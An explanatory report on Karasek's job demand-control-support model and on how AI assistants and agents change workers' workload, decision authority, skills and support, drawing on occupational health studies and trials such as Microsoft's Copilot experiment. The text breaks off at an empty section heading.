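# How AI assistants change their users' control, workload and skills at work, and how to measure it

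## What is the job demand-control-support model?

The job demand-control-support model is the most widely used theory in occupational health research of what makes a job wear people down, a question researchers have studied for almost half a century. It explains strain by how much a job demands, how much control the worker has over meeting those demands, and how much support colleagues and supervisors give. AI tools could change all three, and their effect on users' health is part of whether they make jobs better or worse.

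An AI assistant is a system that workers use for help while they do a task. Many such products are called "copilots". An AI agent carries out many steps of a task by itself while a person directs, checks or approves its work.

Job demands are the psychological load of a job, including the amount of work, its pace, time pressure and conflicting requests, but not physical exertion. Job control, also called decision latitude, consists of decision authority and skill discretion. Decision authority is the freedom to decide how, when and in what order to do one's work, which is what people usually mean by autonomy. Skill discretion is the chance to use and develop a range of skills. *The Demand–Control Model as a Predictor of Depressive Symptoms* (Burr, Müller and colleagues, 2021) lists the statements in the standard questionnaire. For example, "My job requires working very fast" measures demands,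 "I have a lot of say about what happens in my job" measures decision authority, and "My job requires that I learn new things" measures skill discretion. Social support is practical and emotional help from colleagues and supervisors.

The terms "job strain" and "strain" mean different things. Job strain is the combination of high demands and low control in a job. According to the theory, it causes strain, which is exhaustion, anxiety, depression or burnout in the worker.

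### Karasek's model

The theory goes back to Karasek's *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), which aimed to combine the work of two groups of researchers who had ignored each other. Those studying job satisfaction measured how much freedom and skill a job allowed but mostly left out workload, while those studying stress and illness measured pressures but left out freedom. This split left researchers with findings they could not explain. For example, a 1971 American survey found that executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, yet people in higher-status occupations were more satisfied and mentally healthier despite feeling more tension. Karasek argued that the researchers had left out control, which executives have and assembly-line workers lack.

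In the model's proposed mechanism, demands put a person into an energised state. If the person can respond by reordering the work, changing the method or putting something off, the energy goes into action. If rules, machines or supervisors prevent this, the arousal stays and turns into strain. An observer of restaurants in the 1940s saw something like this in the lunchtime rush, when the waitresses who suffered most were those who had not learned to get ahead of their customers and steer them.

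Combining high or low demands with high or low control gives four types of job. The occupations below come from *Demand/Control Model* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational health. The entry places each occupation by the average answers of American workers, which predate most of today's office software.

| Job type | Demands | Control | Predicted effect | Typical occupations |
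|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-strain | High | Low | Most strain | Assemblers, freight handlers, cooks, waiters, telephone operators |
| Active | High | High | Moderate strain, new skills | Lawyers, physicians, engineers, nurses, managers |
| Low-strain | Low | High | Least strain | Repairmen, foresters, sales clerks, natural scientists |
| Passive | Low | Low | Moderate strain, loss of skills | Billing clerks, transport operatives, janitors |

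This scheme is useful only if demands and control vary separately. Their correlation was only 0.11 in Karasek's American data and 0.25 in the Swedish data, so many people had heavy workloads without the authority to match. Decision authority and skill discretion were more closely correlated (0.48 in the American data), so Karasek added them into one scale. Swedish researchers had already described lumber graders as an exception, because their work took a lot of skill but left them almost nothing to decide.

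Karasek gave the model a specific mathematical form, which he called "relative excess": strain rises with the amount by which demands exceed control.

strain = a + b × (demands − control)

Under this equation one more unit of demands adds the same strain, b, to every job, and one more unit of control takes the same amount away. Many later researchers read the model as something stronger, usually called buffering, in which control changes how much demands hurt:

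strain = a + b × demands − c × control − d × (demands × control)

Here one more unit of demands adds b − d × control, so the same increase in work does less harm to a person with more control. If control buffers demands in this way, it matters most in the busiest jobs, whereas if the effects simply add up, taking control away harms people with light workloads as much as people with heavy ones.

The model also predicts when workers learn. In an active job, a worker who meets a new difficulty can choose how to deal with it, and if the choice works, it becomes part of what the worker knows how to do. In this account, learning requires both the difficulty and the freedom to choose a response. A passive job has neither, and the ILO Encyclopaedia describes the result as a gradual loss of skills already acquired. Demands therefore raise strain but also give workers opportunities to learn, while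 control lowers strain and increases learning. A later version of the theory adds that, over time, strain makes people less able to learn and mastery makes them less easily strained.

There was less evidence for the learning prediction than for the strain prediction. Karasek found in 1979 that passive jobs were unusually dissatisfying, and he and others found that people in them took less part in leisure and political activity, and that their participation fell further over the years. These are signs of withdrawal, but nobody in that early research tested whether passive workers had become worse at their jobs.

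### The original test

Karasek tested the strain prediction on national surveys of working men in the United States (1972) and Sweden (1968 and 1974). He excluded women because housework complicated the relation between job and health. This was a serious omission because women in low-control jobs also tend to face higher demands, and women are several times as likely as men to hold high-strain jobs.

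Workers in the American survey reported whether their job required them to work fast, work hard and do a great deal, and whether they had enough time. They also answered eight questions on control. Symptoms fell into two groups, exhaustion (tired in the morning, worn out in the evening) and depression (nervousness, anxiety, worry, poor sleep, low mood). Karasek then compared the 10% of workers with the most job strain to the 10% with the least.

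| Share of men with severe symptoms | Highest tenth of job strain | Lowest tenth of job strain |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, United States | 43% | 17% |
| Depression, Sweden | 30% | 11% |
| Exhaustion, United States | 34% | 11% |
| Exhaustion, Sweden | 49% | 20% |

High-strain jobs also went with more sick days and more use of tranquillisers and sleeping pills.

A single survey cannot show whether bad jobs make people depressed or depressed people end up in bad jobs. The Swedish surveys helped answer this question because interviewers asked the same 1,926 men the same questions six years apart. Exhaustion and depression generally rise with age, and they rose in this sample, but they declined among men whose job strain had fallen. The pattern was the same for men who had reported symptoms in 1968 and men who had not. Fixed traits such as upbringing or temperament cannot easily explain a change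 over time.

Karasek also checked whether unhappy workers were simply describing their jobs as worse than they were. Government evaluators in Sweden had rated how much education each occupation required, and when he used their ratings in place of the workers' own, he got about the same results. But the Swedish measure of control covered only the skill a job required and whether it was repetitive, with no question on decision authority, and there was no outside rating of demands.

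### Social support

Karasek listed the omission of social relations as a limitation of his study. Jeffrey Johnson in 1986, and then Johnson and Ellen Hall in 1988, added social support to the model as a third dimension. They predicted that health would be worst in jobs with high demands, low control and little support, a combination researchers call iso-strain (for isolated job strain). According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, several studies of chronic disease supported this prediction.

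Support remains the least settled part of the model. It is less consistently linked with chronic disease than control is, and dealing with colleagues can raise tension as well as lower it. Support is also hard to separate from control in practice. When employers give teams more authority over their work, they also change how team members deal with each other. Cutting coffee breaks and casual conversation to improve efficiency reduces both workers' freedom and their contact with colleagues.

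### Depression and heart disease

The largest synthesis on depression suggests that job strain is linked to it, but probably less strongly than the published literature implies. In *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression*, Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues (2017) pooled six published studies that had followed 27,461 people and used clinical diagnoses. Workers with job strain were 1.77 times as likely as others to become depressed (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.13). The team then obtained unpublished data on about 120,000 people from 14 Nordic and British studies, used hospital records to measure depression, and published its analysis plan before starting. In those data, workers with job strain were 1.27 times as likely as others to become depressed (1.04 to 1.55).

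Part of the gap may come from a difference in the outcomes measured. Hospitals see the severe cases, while the published studies also counted milder depression, which bad jobs may do more to bring on. Another possible cause is publication bias, for which there is a precedent. In the same consortium's earlier analysis of heart disease, the relative risk was 1.43 in studies that had already published on the question and 1.16 in studies that had not. As a rough estimate of the effect, 1.27 is the safer figure because journals' preference for striking results played no part in selecting it.

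Even that figure may overstate the causal effect. When Madsen and colleagues adjusted for how many depressive symptoms people already had at the start, it fell to 1.03, which is almost no effect. The adjustment is hard to interpret. It removes a bias if low mood makes people rate their jobs harshly, but it removes the effect under study if bad jobs first cause mild symptoms and later a hospital visit. The follow-up data supported both explanations. Among people without symptoms, those with job strain had a 39 percent higher risk of developing them later. People with symptoms but no job strain were 46 percent more likely than others to report job strain later.

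The associations with heart disease are smaller again. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* (Rugulies, Framke and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier meta-analyses with hazard ratios of 1.23 and 1.33. The paper's own study covered 1.66 million Danish employees. It estimated job strain from occupation, age and sex instead of asking each person, so workers who rated their jobs more negatively because they were ill could not distort the result. The hazard ratio for job strain was 1.10 (1.07 to 1.13). This may be an underestimate, because the method put half the Danish workforce in the job strain group, compared with about 17 percent of people in the studies Madsen's team pooled, which used individual answers.

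The Danish records also made it possible to test whether leaving job strain lowers the risk of heart disease, which most studies cannot do. Leaving did not lower the risk within a year. People who had just left job strain had 1.20 times the risk of people who had never been in it, the same as people who had just entered it. People who stayed in it had 1.07 times the risk. A year is a short time in which to see changes in heart disease, and people may leave hard jobs because they are already unwell. Still, the result does not support the idea that improving a job quickly reverses the harm.

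### Control by itself

Of the two components of job strain, low control is more consistently linked to depression than high demands. In unpublished data from Madsen and colleagues, low control predicted hospital-treated depression, but high demands did not. *Adverse Psychosocial Work Environments and Depression* (Siegrist and Wege, 2020) describes a similar pattern in a Swedish review of depressive symptoms. High control was associated with lower odds of symptoms across 19 studies (odds ratio 0.73), while findings on demands were inconsistent and generally of lower quality.

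*Psychosocial working conditions and the risk of diagnosed depression* (Almroth, Hemmingsson and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of the question, followed about 3 million workers in Sweden for roughly ten years. It measured control only as decision authority, meaning whether people in an occupation could choose their tasks, set their pace, take breaks when they liked and structure the work. Men in the fifth of jobs with the least authority had 1.43 times the depression risk of men in the fifth with the most. For women the figure was 1.27. Workers in high-demand jobs had slightly less depression than others. Compared with men in low-strain jobs, men in passive jobs had 1.23 times the risk and men in high-strain jobs had 1.26 times the risk, so a light workload did little to make up for low control.

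The evidence that demands do not matter is weak, because Almroth's team gave every worker the average score for their occupation. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, differences between occupations account for 40 to 45 percent of the variation in control but only 7 percent of the variation in demands. The rest is between people with the same job title, so occupational averages miss it. The evidence that control matters is good, although high-authority jobs also tend to pay better and the study adjusted for education but not for income.

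It is less certain which half of control, decision authority or skill discretion, matters more. In the five-year study of 2,212 German employees by Burr and colleagues, low decision authority raised the risk of depressive symptoms by 30 percent and low skill discretion by 18 percent. Only the figure for authority was statistically significant, but the two did not differ reliably in the main analysis. The results of a larger study of British civil servants also pointed towards authority mattering more.

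### The dispute over interaction

Researchers have looked for buffering since the 1980s and have mostly not found it. Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues (2010), in *Ten years on*, reviewed 83 studies from 1998 to 2007. When the sample was large enough, demands, control and support nearly always had separate effects on general well-being, but evidence that control softened the effect of demands was very weak overall. Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu (2021), in *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands, Resources*, reached a similar conclusion from 77 samples and more than 141,000 people. Huth and Chung-Yan (2023), in *Quantifying the Evidence for the Absence of the Job Demands and Job*, used Bayesian methods, which can weigh the evidence that an effect is absent, while a conventional test can only fail to find one. They judged the evidence for the absence of buffering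 to be strong.

In the German study, for example, the risk of depressive symptoms was 1.42 times as high in passive jobs and 1.31 times as high in active jobs as in low-strain jobs. If the effects of low control and high demands simply add up, the risk in high-strain jobs should be 1 + 0.42 + 0.31 = 1.73 times as high. The observed figure was 1.51, and the difference was well within chance. The sample was too small to be conclusive on its own, since it had only about an even chance of detecting a risk 1.5 times as high.

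Defenders of the model have two replies. Karasek made one in the original paper, where he conceded that his data gave "only moderate evidence" of interaction in the strict sense. He pointed out that the relative-excess equation is often indistinguishable from plain addition, and that the usual statistical tests found nothing significant even for patterns that were obvious to the eye in his job satisfaction data. So a failed test for buffering does not refute the model as he wrote it. This is fair, but if the model is only that demands harm workers and control helps them, it is less distinctive than the textbook version. Insensitive tests are also a poor explanation for null results in samples of more than 100,000 people.

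The other reply is that studies have measured control too broadly. Wall, Jackson and colleagues (1996), in *The demands-control model of job strain*, argued that decision latitude combines control with task variety and learning opportunities, while the theory is about control alone. In a sample of 1,451 manufacturing employees, they found clear buffering with a focused measure of control and no equivalent effect with the broad one. Häusser's team found that buffering tended to appear when the type of control matched the type of demand. Being free to choose one's methods, for instance, may not help someone much if their problem is an immovable deadline. The argument is plausible, but it has only one good demonstration, and many studies using broader measures found no buffering.

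Employers can rely on the separate effects of demands and control. More control is worth having at any workload, but employers should not count on it to make a punishing workload harmless. The lesson of Wall's work for studies of AI tools is to measure decision authority and skill discretion separately, because software could easily raise one and lower the other.

### The job demands-resources model

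Many studies of AI at work use a newer framework, Arnold Bakker and Evangelia Demerouti's job demands-resources model. It divides all working conditions into demands, which require effort, and resources, which help people cope and reach their goals. Control and support are two of many resources. According to *Contextualising the job demands–resources model*, a study of healthcare professions, high demands put workers at risk of exhaustion, and a lack of resources puts them at risk of disengagement. Nursing assistants in that study reported lighter demands than physicians and registered nurses but had fewer resources, which may leave them at greater risk of both exhaustion and disengagement.

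The newer model keeps the buffering hypothesis, along with its difficulties, and adds a "boosting" hypothesis. According to *Demand–Resource Profiles and Job Satisfaction in the Healthcare Sector*, high demands may strengthen the good effects of resources, because people with enough resources can treat a hard task as a challenge. This is close to Karasek's idea of the active job.

The job demands-resources model is attractive because it is broad. The older demand-control model dates from an industrial economy of fixed hierarchies and has no separate place for pay, recognition or job security. Siegrist and Wege describe a rival theory built around those three, in which stress comes from high effort and low reward. In the job demands-resources model, a researcher can simply add all three to the list of demands and resources, and can add feedback or software too.

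Combining control with other resources in a single total can hide a change in control. The ILO Encyclopaedia argues against subtracting the harms of demands from the benefits of resources, because a single balance cannot predict both strain and learning. Suppose a tool makes a job easier but also more closely scripted. The balance of demands and resources may stay the same or improve. In Karasek's model, however, the job has become more passive, which is predicted to reduce workers' skill and initiative. A study of AI that reports only "resources" does not show whether workers gained any control over their work.

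### Are decisions a burden or a protection?

Engineers and psychologists who design control rooms and software mostly work from a different theory, which treats the mind as a processor with limited capacity. On this view, mental workload is the effort a task takes, and people are overloaded when a task presents more information than they can handle. Decisions use up capacity, so a job with more decisions should be more tiring.

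Karasek argued that constraints on making decisions cause harm, and he thought the literature on the burden of executive decisions had overlooked this. In his data, people with more chance to use their skills and make decisions had fewer symptoms at every level of demands. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that most workplace evidence favours the demand-control model, but that decisions can also cause overload in laboratory experiments.

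Both sides are partly right, because they measure different things over different periods. Laboratory researchers count the choices a task forces on a person and ask about effort minutes later. Epidemiologists ask whether people can decide how to do their work, and look at their health years later. Someone who must accept or reject an AI agent's output two hundred times a day makes many decisions but has almost no decision authority, because the queue fixes the order, the pace and the options. Both theories predict problems for that person. They disagree about a colleague who can choose which tasks to give the agent, when to step in and when to ignore it. A cognitive psychologist would count those choices as extra load, whereas Karasek would count them as protection against strain.

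Karasek saw signs that symptoms level off or even begin to rise once people have a great deal of decision latitude, and he warned that giving managers still more responsibility might only increase their strain. The ILO Encyclopaedia concedes that the model fails for the most senior executives, because making decisions is their main task and therefore the main demand on them.

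## How could an AI assistant change a job?

The demand-control-support model makes no prediction about AI, so we first have to work out how an AI assistant could change demands, control and support. In theory, each could rise or fall. Koch and Lodefalk (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, point out that demands should fall if workers have fewer tedious tasks and keep the same pace, but rise if the remaining work speeds up or workers begin to fear for their jobs.

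Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, reached a similar conclusion about workplace technology in general. They reviewed its effects on autonomy, use of skill, feedback, relations with other people, and demands, and found examples of improvement and deterioration in all five. Much depended on how managers divided up the work. In a 1990 study of computer-controlled manufacturing, for example, production went better and operators had higher well-being when they could fix faults themselves instead of leaving them to specialists, especially on systems with many disturbances.

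An account in which everything depends on circumstances is hard to prove wrong, but it gives researchers a reason to record how an employer introduced a tool as well as which tool it was. Workers have less say than employers in these choices. Parker and Grote observe that technology usually benefits employers more than employees because employers have more power, and that highly skilled workers get more of the gains in autonomy.

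### Job demands

A rough measure of time pressure is the share of the working day that a job fills:

time pressure = number of cases × minutes per case ÷ minutes available

Taking tasks away lowers the number of cases a worker handles, which makes the day easier if nothing fills the gap. In a survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that users of generative AI saved 3.8 percent of their time and took it as slack instead of producing more. But routine tasks can also be a rest. Koch and Lodefalk cite a warning, from 90 case studies in manufacturing and finance, that AI can make a job faster and more complex and remove the natural breaks that routine work provides.

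Checking an assistant's work takes back some of the time it saves. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift in the user's role from producing work to evaluating it. People checking work they didn't write have to figure out why each part is there, which they would already know if they had written it. In one early experiment with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, programmers had no intuition about where the bugs might be in code they had not written. They failed to finish their tasks more often than with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Newer tools leave less to correct, but someone who is answerable for the result still has to read it.

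Checking the AI's output may also fall to someone other than the user. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company as they took up AI coding tools. The developers submitted many more code changes, and the number each reviewer had to handle roughly doubled. A study that measured only how long it takes to write code would miss this extra reviewing.

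Automation often takes the easy cases first. Suppose an insurance claims handler spends two hours a day on 30 easy claims (4 minutes each) and four hours on 10 hard ones (24 minutes each). If software settles the easy claims and the employer fills the freed time with hard ones, the handler deals with 15 hard claims a day, 50% more than before. This extra load would not show up in working hours, which stay the same, or in the total number of claims, which falls from 40 to 15.

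Employers may also raise targets once output rises. If AI cuts the time per case by 20 percent, a 25 percent higher target uses up all the time saved, and a larger increase makes the job more pressured than before. Some employers raise targets before output rises. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of finished code changes within twelve months. Output did not come close to doubling until the tenth month. Managers can also add pressure without setting a formal target. A software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and so assign more work in less time.

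Workers may also take on a wider range of tasks because more seems feasible. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish evidence that about 8 percent of chatbot users have entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to 17 percent where employers actively promote it. If workers choose the new tasks, demands and skill discretion rise together, which makes the job more active. Another participant in the technostress study had to take over data science work after AI-related layoffs. The prediction is worse for that person, whose demands rose without any choice.

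### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote about control rooms in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

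Watching an automated process is difficult because even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator also has to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes them better than a person. Taking over is difficult because skills decay without use, and a failure calls for more skill than usual. Operators who have not been running the process also do not know its current state. In manual plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

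In the demand-control model, such a job is passive on most days and high-strain on the worst ones, and a yearly average would hide both. Bainbridge called the job very boring but very responsible, with no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual control during the night shift unless managers were present.

The analogy with AI assistants is imperfect. Control-room operators wait for rare events, whereas someone using an AI assistant gets a steady stream of output, so overload is more likely than boredom. A lawyer with a doubtful draft can also take an hour to think, unlike a pilot in an emergency. The argument about skill applies better to AI assistants, because it depends only on how much practice people get.

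### Job control and the levels of automation

Control over an AI tool includes whether to use it and whether to overrule its output, as well as the older questions of method, pace and order. Engineers have a scale for part of this. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do each of these to a different degree. For choosing and acting, they used a scale of ten levels, condensed here:

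| Level | What the software does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list or a single suggestion | Choose and act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | Veto |
| 7–9 | Acts first, then informs the person always, on request or at its own discretion | Correct afterwards |
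| 10 | Acts without involving the person | Nothing |

An assistant that drafts one reply is at level 4 of the scale. An AI agent that waits for approval before acting is at level 5, and one that edits files and then lists its changes is at level 7. The scale was meant for designers. They should first consider how each level affects the user's mental workload, awareness of the situation, skill and tendency to over-trust the software, and then how reliable the software is and how serious its mistakes would be.

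The level does not measure decision authority, because it leaves out who chose the level and how hard it is to overrule the software. A worker who must justify every rejected suggestion at level 4 may have less authority than one who can hand a tedious task to a level 7 agent and take it back at will. Similarly, workers control the pace and order of their work if they open the assistant when they want, but not if it brings up the next case as soon as they finish the last.

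Some employers no longer let workers choose whether to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Being able to change the output also seems to matter. Parker and Grote describe a forecasting experiment in which people who could modify an algorithm trusted it more, performed better and were more satisfied with the work.

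### The autonomy paradox

Workers can lose control through their own choices about how to use a technology. Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, studied professionals who used mobile email devices to work where and when they liked. In the short term, each person gained flexibility and peace of mind. But someone who answers an email late in the evening leads colleagues and clients to expect answers then. As these expectations grew, the professionals found it harder to disconnect and ended up using the devices everywhere and all the time. They still saw each decision to do so as evidence of their autonomy.

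AI could start the same process with output instead of availability. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company. She told Laura Counts in an interview that employees took on more with AI, often without being asked, and that the extra effort could gradually become the standard. According to Fortune (2026), workers in the same study felt implicit pressure when they saw their colleagues all doing more.

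This probably depends on whether other people notice the extra output, because only then can it raise their expectations. The Korean workers who took the time they saved as slack had no extra output to show. The paradox also makes control harder to measure, because people may sincerely report having a lot of say over their work even when group norms determine most of what they do. A trial that gives AI to only a few members of each team may miss the effect, because norms are more likely to shift once most people have the tool.

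### Skill and social support

Workers get less practice at the tasks an assistant does for them. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which suggests that experienced workers will lose some of their skill. People also build this knowledge only by using it and seeing the result, so newcomers may never acquire it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the ability to evaluate output is also likely to erode without practice, which would leave workers less able to do the checking that AI adds to their jobs.

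Surgical robots provide a precedent. Parker and Grote describe a 2018 study in which the robots led senior surgeons to do more of the work themselves and leave trainees the routine parts. The trainees finished their training legally allowed to perform robotic operations but without the skill to do so.

An assistant can also show newcomers how an expert would handle a problem long before they would have worked it out alone. Whether they learn from this should depend on how they use it. In Karasek's account, people learn when they face a difficulty and can choose how to respond. Newcomers should then learn more from comparing a suggested answer with their own attempt than from sending it unread, which involves neither facing the difficulty nor choosing a response. A person's work with the assistant may therefore improve while their work without it gets worse, and only a test without the assistant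 would show this.

Workers who can ask an assistant may ask their colleagues less. They get an answer at once without interrupting anyone, which lowers demands on them and their colleagues. But colleagues also learn from such questions when someone is struggling, and newcomers get to know people by asking them. Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge argue in *GenAI and the psychology of work* that generative AI can frustrate the needs for competence, autonomy and connection with other people.

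Help can also decline in less obvious ways. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Reviewers pass on knowledge through such comments, so developers may have lost some support without anyone intending it.

Workers' existing habits may determine whether a new technology helps them or makes them less relevant. Parker and Grote describe an intensive care ward where senior doctors began doing their rounds through a mobile video robot. Trainees who already prepared by talking to the nurses had richer discussions than before, but those who had only read the records became increasingly irrelevant because the doctors now talked directly to the nurses.

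### From AI assistant to algorithmic management

An AI assistant helps the person who operates it, whereas algorithmic management is software that allocates, monitors or evaluates people's work on behalf of an employer, as when Uber's app assigns rides and tracks drivers. Algorithmic management should reduce workers' decision authority and add a demand, because they have to keep their performance figures up as well as do the job. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites a Danish survey from before generative AI that fits this prediction. Where AI directed workers instead of informing them, they had less autonomy and tighter constraints on their pace.

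One product can do both, because AI assistants produce detailed logs. He and colleagues had monthly records of each developer's AI-written lines of code, spending and share of suggestions accepted. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) used OpenAI's data from the workplace version of ChatGPT to study which workers use it, how intensively and for which tasks. These were research projects, but employers also have ordinary reasons to keep logs, such as controlling costs or finding out whether a tool helps.

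The assistant becomes part of algorithmic management when the employer uses its logs to judge individuals. If a worker's acceptance rate counts towards a bonus, the worker can still reject poor suggestions but has a financial reason to accept them. Parker and Grote cite advice that employers should use electronic monitoring only for learning and development, and that such monitoring is less suitable for complex work with a lot of autonomy.

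### A hypothetical example: reply suggestions in customer support

Suppose a customer support agent works 450 minutes a day and takes 10 minutes to answer a case. The employer allows 11 minutes per case and so expects 40 cases a day, which take the agent 400 minutes. The employer then introduces software that drafts a reply to every case. Half the drafts are good, and a case with a good draft takes the agent 6 minutes, including checking the draft.

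At first the drafts are optional and the target stays the same. The agent uses the good drafts and writes the other replies by hand, so 40 cases take 320 minutes. That leaves 130 spare minutes instead of 50, which the agent can spend on breaks, a colleague's question or a difficult complaint. The job has moved towards the low-strain type because demands have fallen and the agent, who can now choose whether to use a draft, has slightly more decision authority.

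The employer then sees in the logs that an average case takes 8 minutes, and sets a new target of 56 cases a day on that basis. Agents must now start from the draft and give a reason if they reject it, which adds a minute to each case with a bad draft. The average rises to 8.5 minutes, so 56 cases take 476 minutes, 26 more than the agent has. To meet the target, the agent can work through breaks or send weak drafts. The agent also gets less practice at writing and has no time for colleagues. The job now has higher demands and less control than before the software arrived, so it has moved towards the high-strain type.

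The employer made two separate decisions here, to require the drafts and to raise the target. Either could have come without the other:

| | 40 cases a day | 56 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts optional | 320 minutes, towards low-strain | 448 minutes, towards active |
| Drafts required | 340 minutes, towards passive | 476 minutes, towards high-strain |

The active version of the job depends on agents having a real choice about whether to use the drafts. An agent who wrote every reply by hand would need 560 minutes for 56 cases, so at that target nobody can ignore the drafts altogether, even if they are officially optional.

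## Do AI assistants reduce the amount of work?

AI assistants cut the time that some tasks take, but there is little sign so far that they shorten the working week. Both can be true, because hours depend on more than speed:

hours worked = number of tasks × time per task + slack

Slack is time at work not spent on any particular task, such as breaks, waiting and chatting. If someone works 40 hours a week, with 36 hours of tasks and 4 of slack, and AI cuts the time each task takes by 5 percent, that frees 1.8 hours a week. The person can work 1.8 fewer hours, which shortens the week, or have 5.8 hours of slack instead of 4, which makes the week less intense. They can also do about 5 percent more tasks, which leaves them as busy as before.

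### Time per task

The best evidence on general office work comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which ran from September 2023 to October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The firms picked about half of the participants at random and gave them a licence for six months, but didn't require them to use the assistant. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each application before and during the trial, but not what they wrote. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft.

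| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of having a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours, per week | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email conversations replied to, per week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Video meeting time per week | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
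| Time in Word per week | 1.6 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time from start to finish of a shared document | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |

Workers with a licence for the AI assistant spent 11 percent less time on email, although on average they used it in only 41 percent of the weeks and a tenth never used it. They replied to about as many conversations as before and about as quickly, so they handled about the same amount of email in less time.

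The larger estimates in the last column are for regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Keen users may differ from other workers in ways that would distort a direct comparison, so the team divided the average effect of a licence by the share of workers who became regular users because they were given one. The published figures imply a share of about 36 percent, and 1.3 hours divided by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours. This calculation attributes the entire saving to regular users. If occasional users also saved time, as seems likely, the true figure for regular users is lower.

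Meetings took as long as before, even though workers used Copilot more often in meetings than anywhere else, for example to summarise what people had said. One possible reason is that people do more of their work in meetings when meetings improve. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may hold more brainstorming sessions once the software can take the notes. The other possible reason is coordination. Anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but a shorter meeting requires everyone's agreement. The trial's details favour the second explanation, because the kinds of meeting people attended hardly changed. The share of meetings that people joined late or left early rose slightly, and a person can decide to do either alone.

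If coordination is the obstacle, workers whose colleagues also have the assistant should change more. Dillon and colleagues found no reliable difference, but their test was weak. The median participant had one close colleague with a licence, and even in the half of the sample whose colleagues had more licences, only 37 percent of close colleagues had one. Because so few colleagues had licences, the trial also cannot show what happens to email when everybody can write it faster, including whether people receive more of it.

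Savings were much smaller in a customer service experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support workers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, all in their first year. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, a randomly chosen half had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The data cover 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the experiment.

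Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. An average chat lasted almost eight minutes, so this saved about five seconds per chat, or roughly a minute and a half over the 19 or so chats a worker handled in a day.

The saving was so small for two reasons. First, workers used the suggestions in only 29 percent of their chats on an average day. Going from never using them to using them in every chat is estimated to cut the time spent identifying the problem by 28 percent and the length of the whole chat by 4 percent. Second, the assistant sped up only a small part of the job. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds on average, and much of the remaining time could be spent contacting the seller or getting approval for a refund, which a better-worded message does not speed up.

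Taobao's workers did not handle noticeably more chats per day or at once. A time saving of 1.1 percent leaves time for only about one extra chat every five days, too few for the experiment to detect. Workers can handle more when the saving is larger, as in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of technical support, where workers with an assistant resolved more cases per hour.

Faster chats did not make the service worse on average. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share who came back with the same problem within three days stayed the same. The results by skill show larger changes but are less trustworthy. Ratings appeared to rise by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers whose ratings had been lowest, and to fall by 0.28 points among the fifth whose ratings had been highest. When they used AI, the top-rated workers also seemed to spend longer in other chats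 before returning to a waiting customer. Ni and colleagues conclude that the assistant disrupted these workers' routine.

However, people who do unusually well or badly in one month tend to be closer to average in the next, with or without AI. The estimated gain of 0.81 points for the lowest-rated workers is almost identical to their simple before-and-after change of 0.80, which suggests that the analysis did not fully correct for this. The apparent harm to the best workers may be partly due to the same effect.

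### Where the saved time goes

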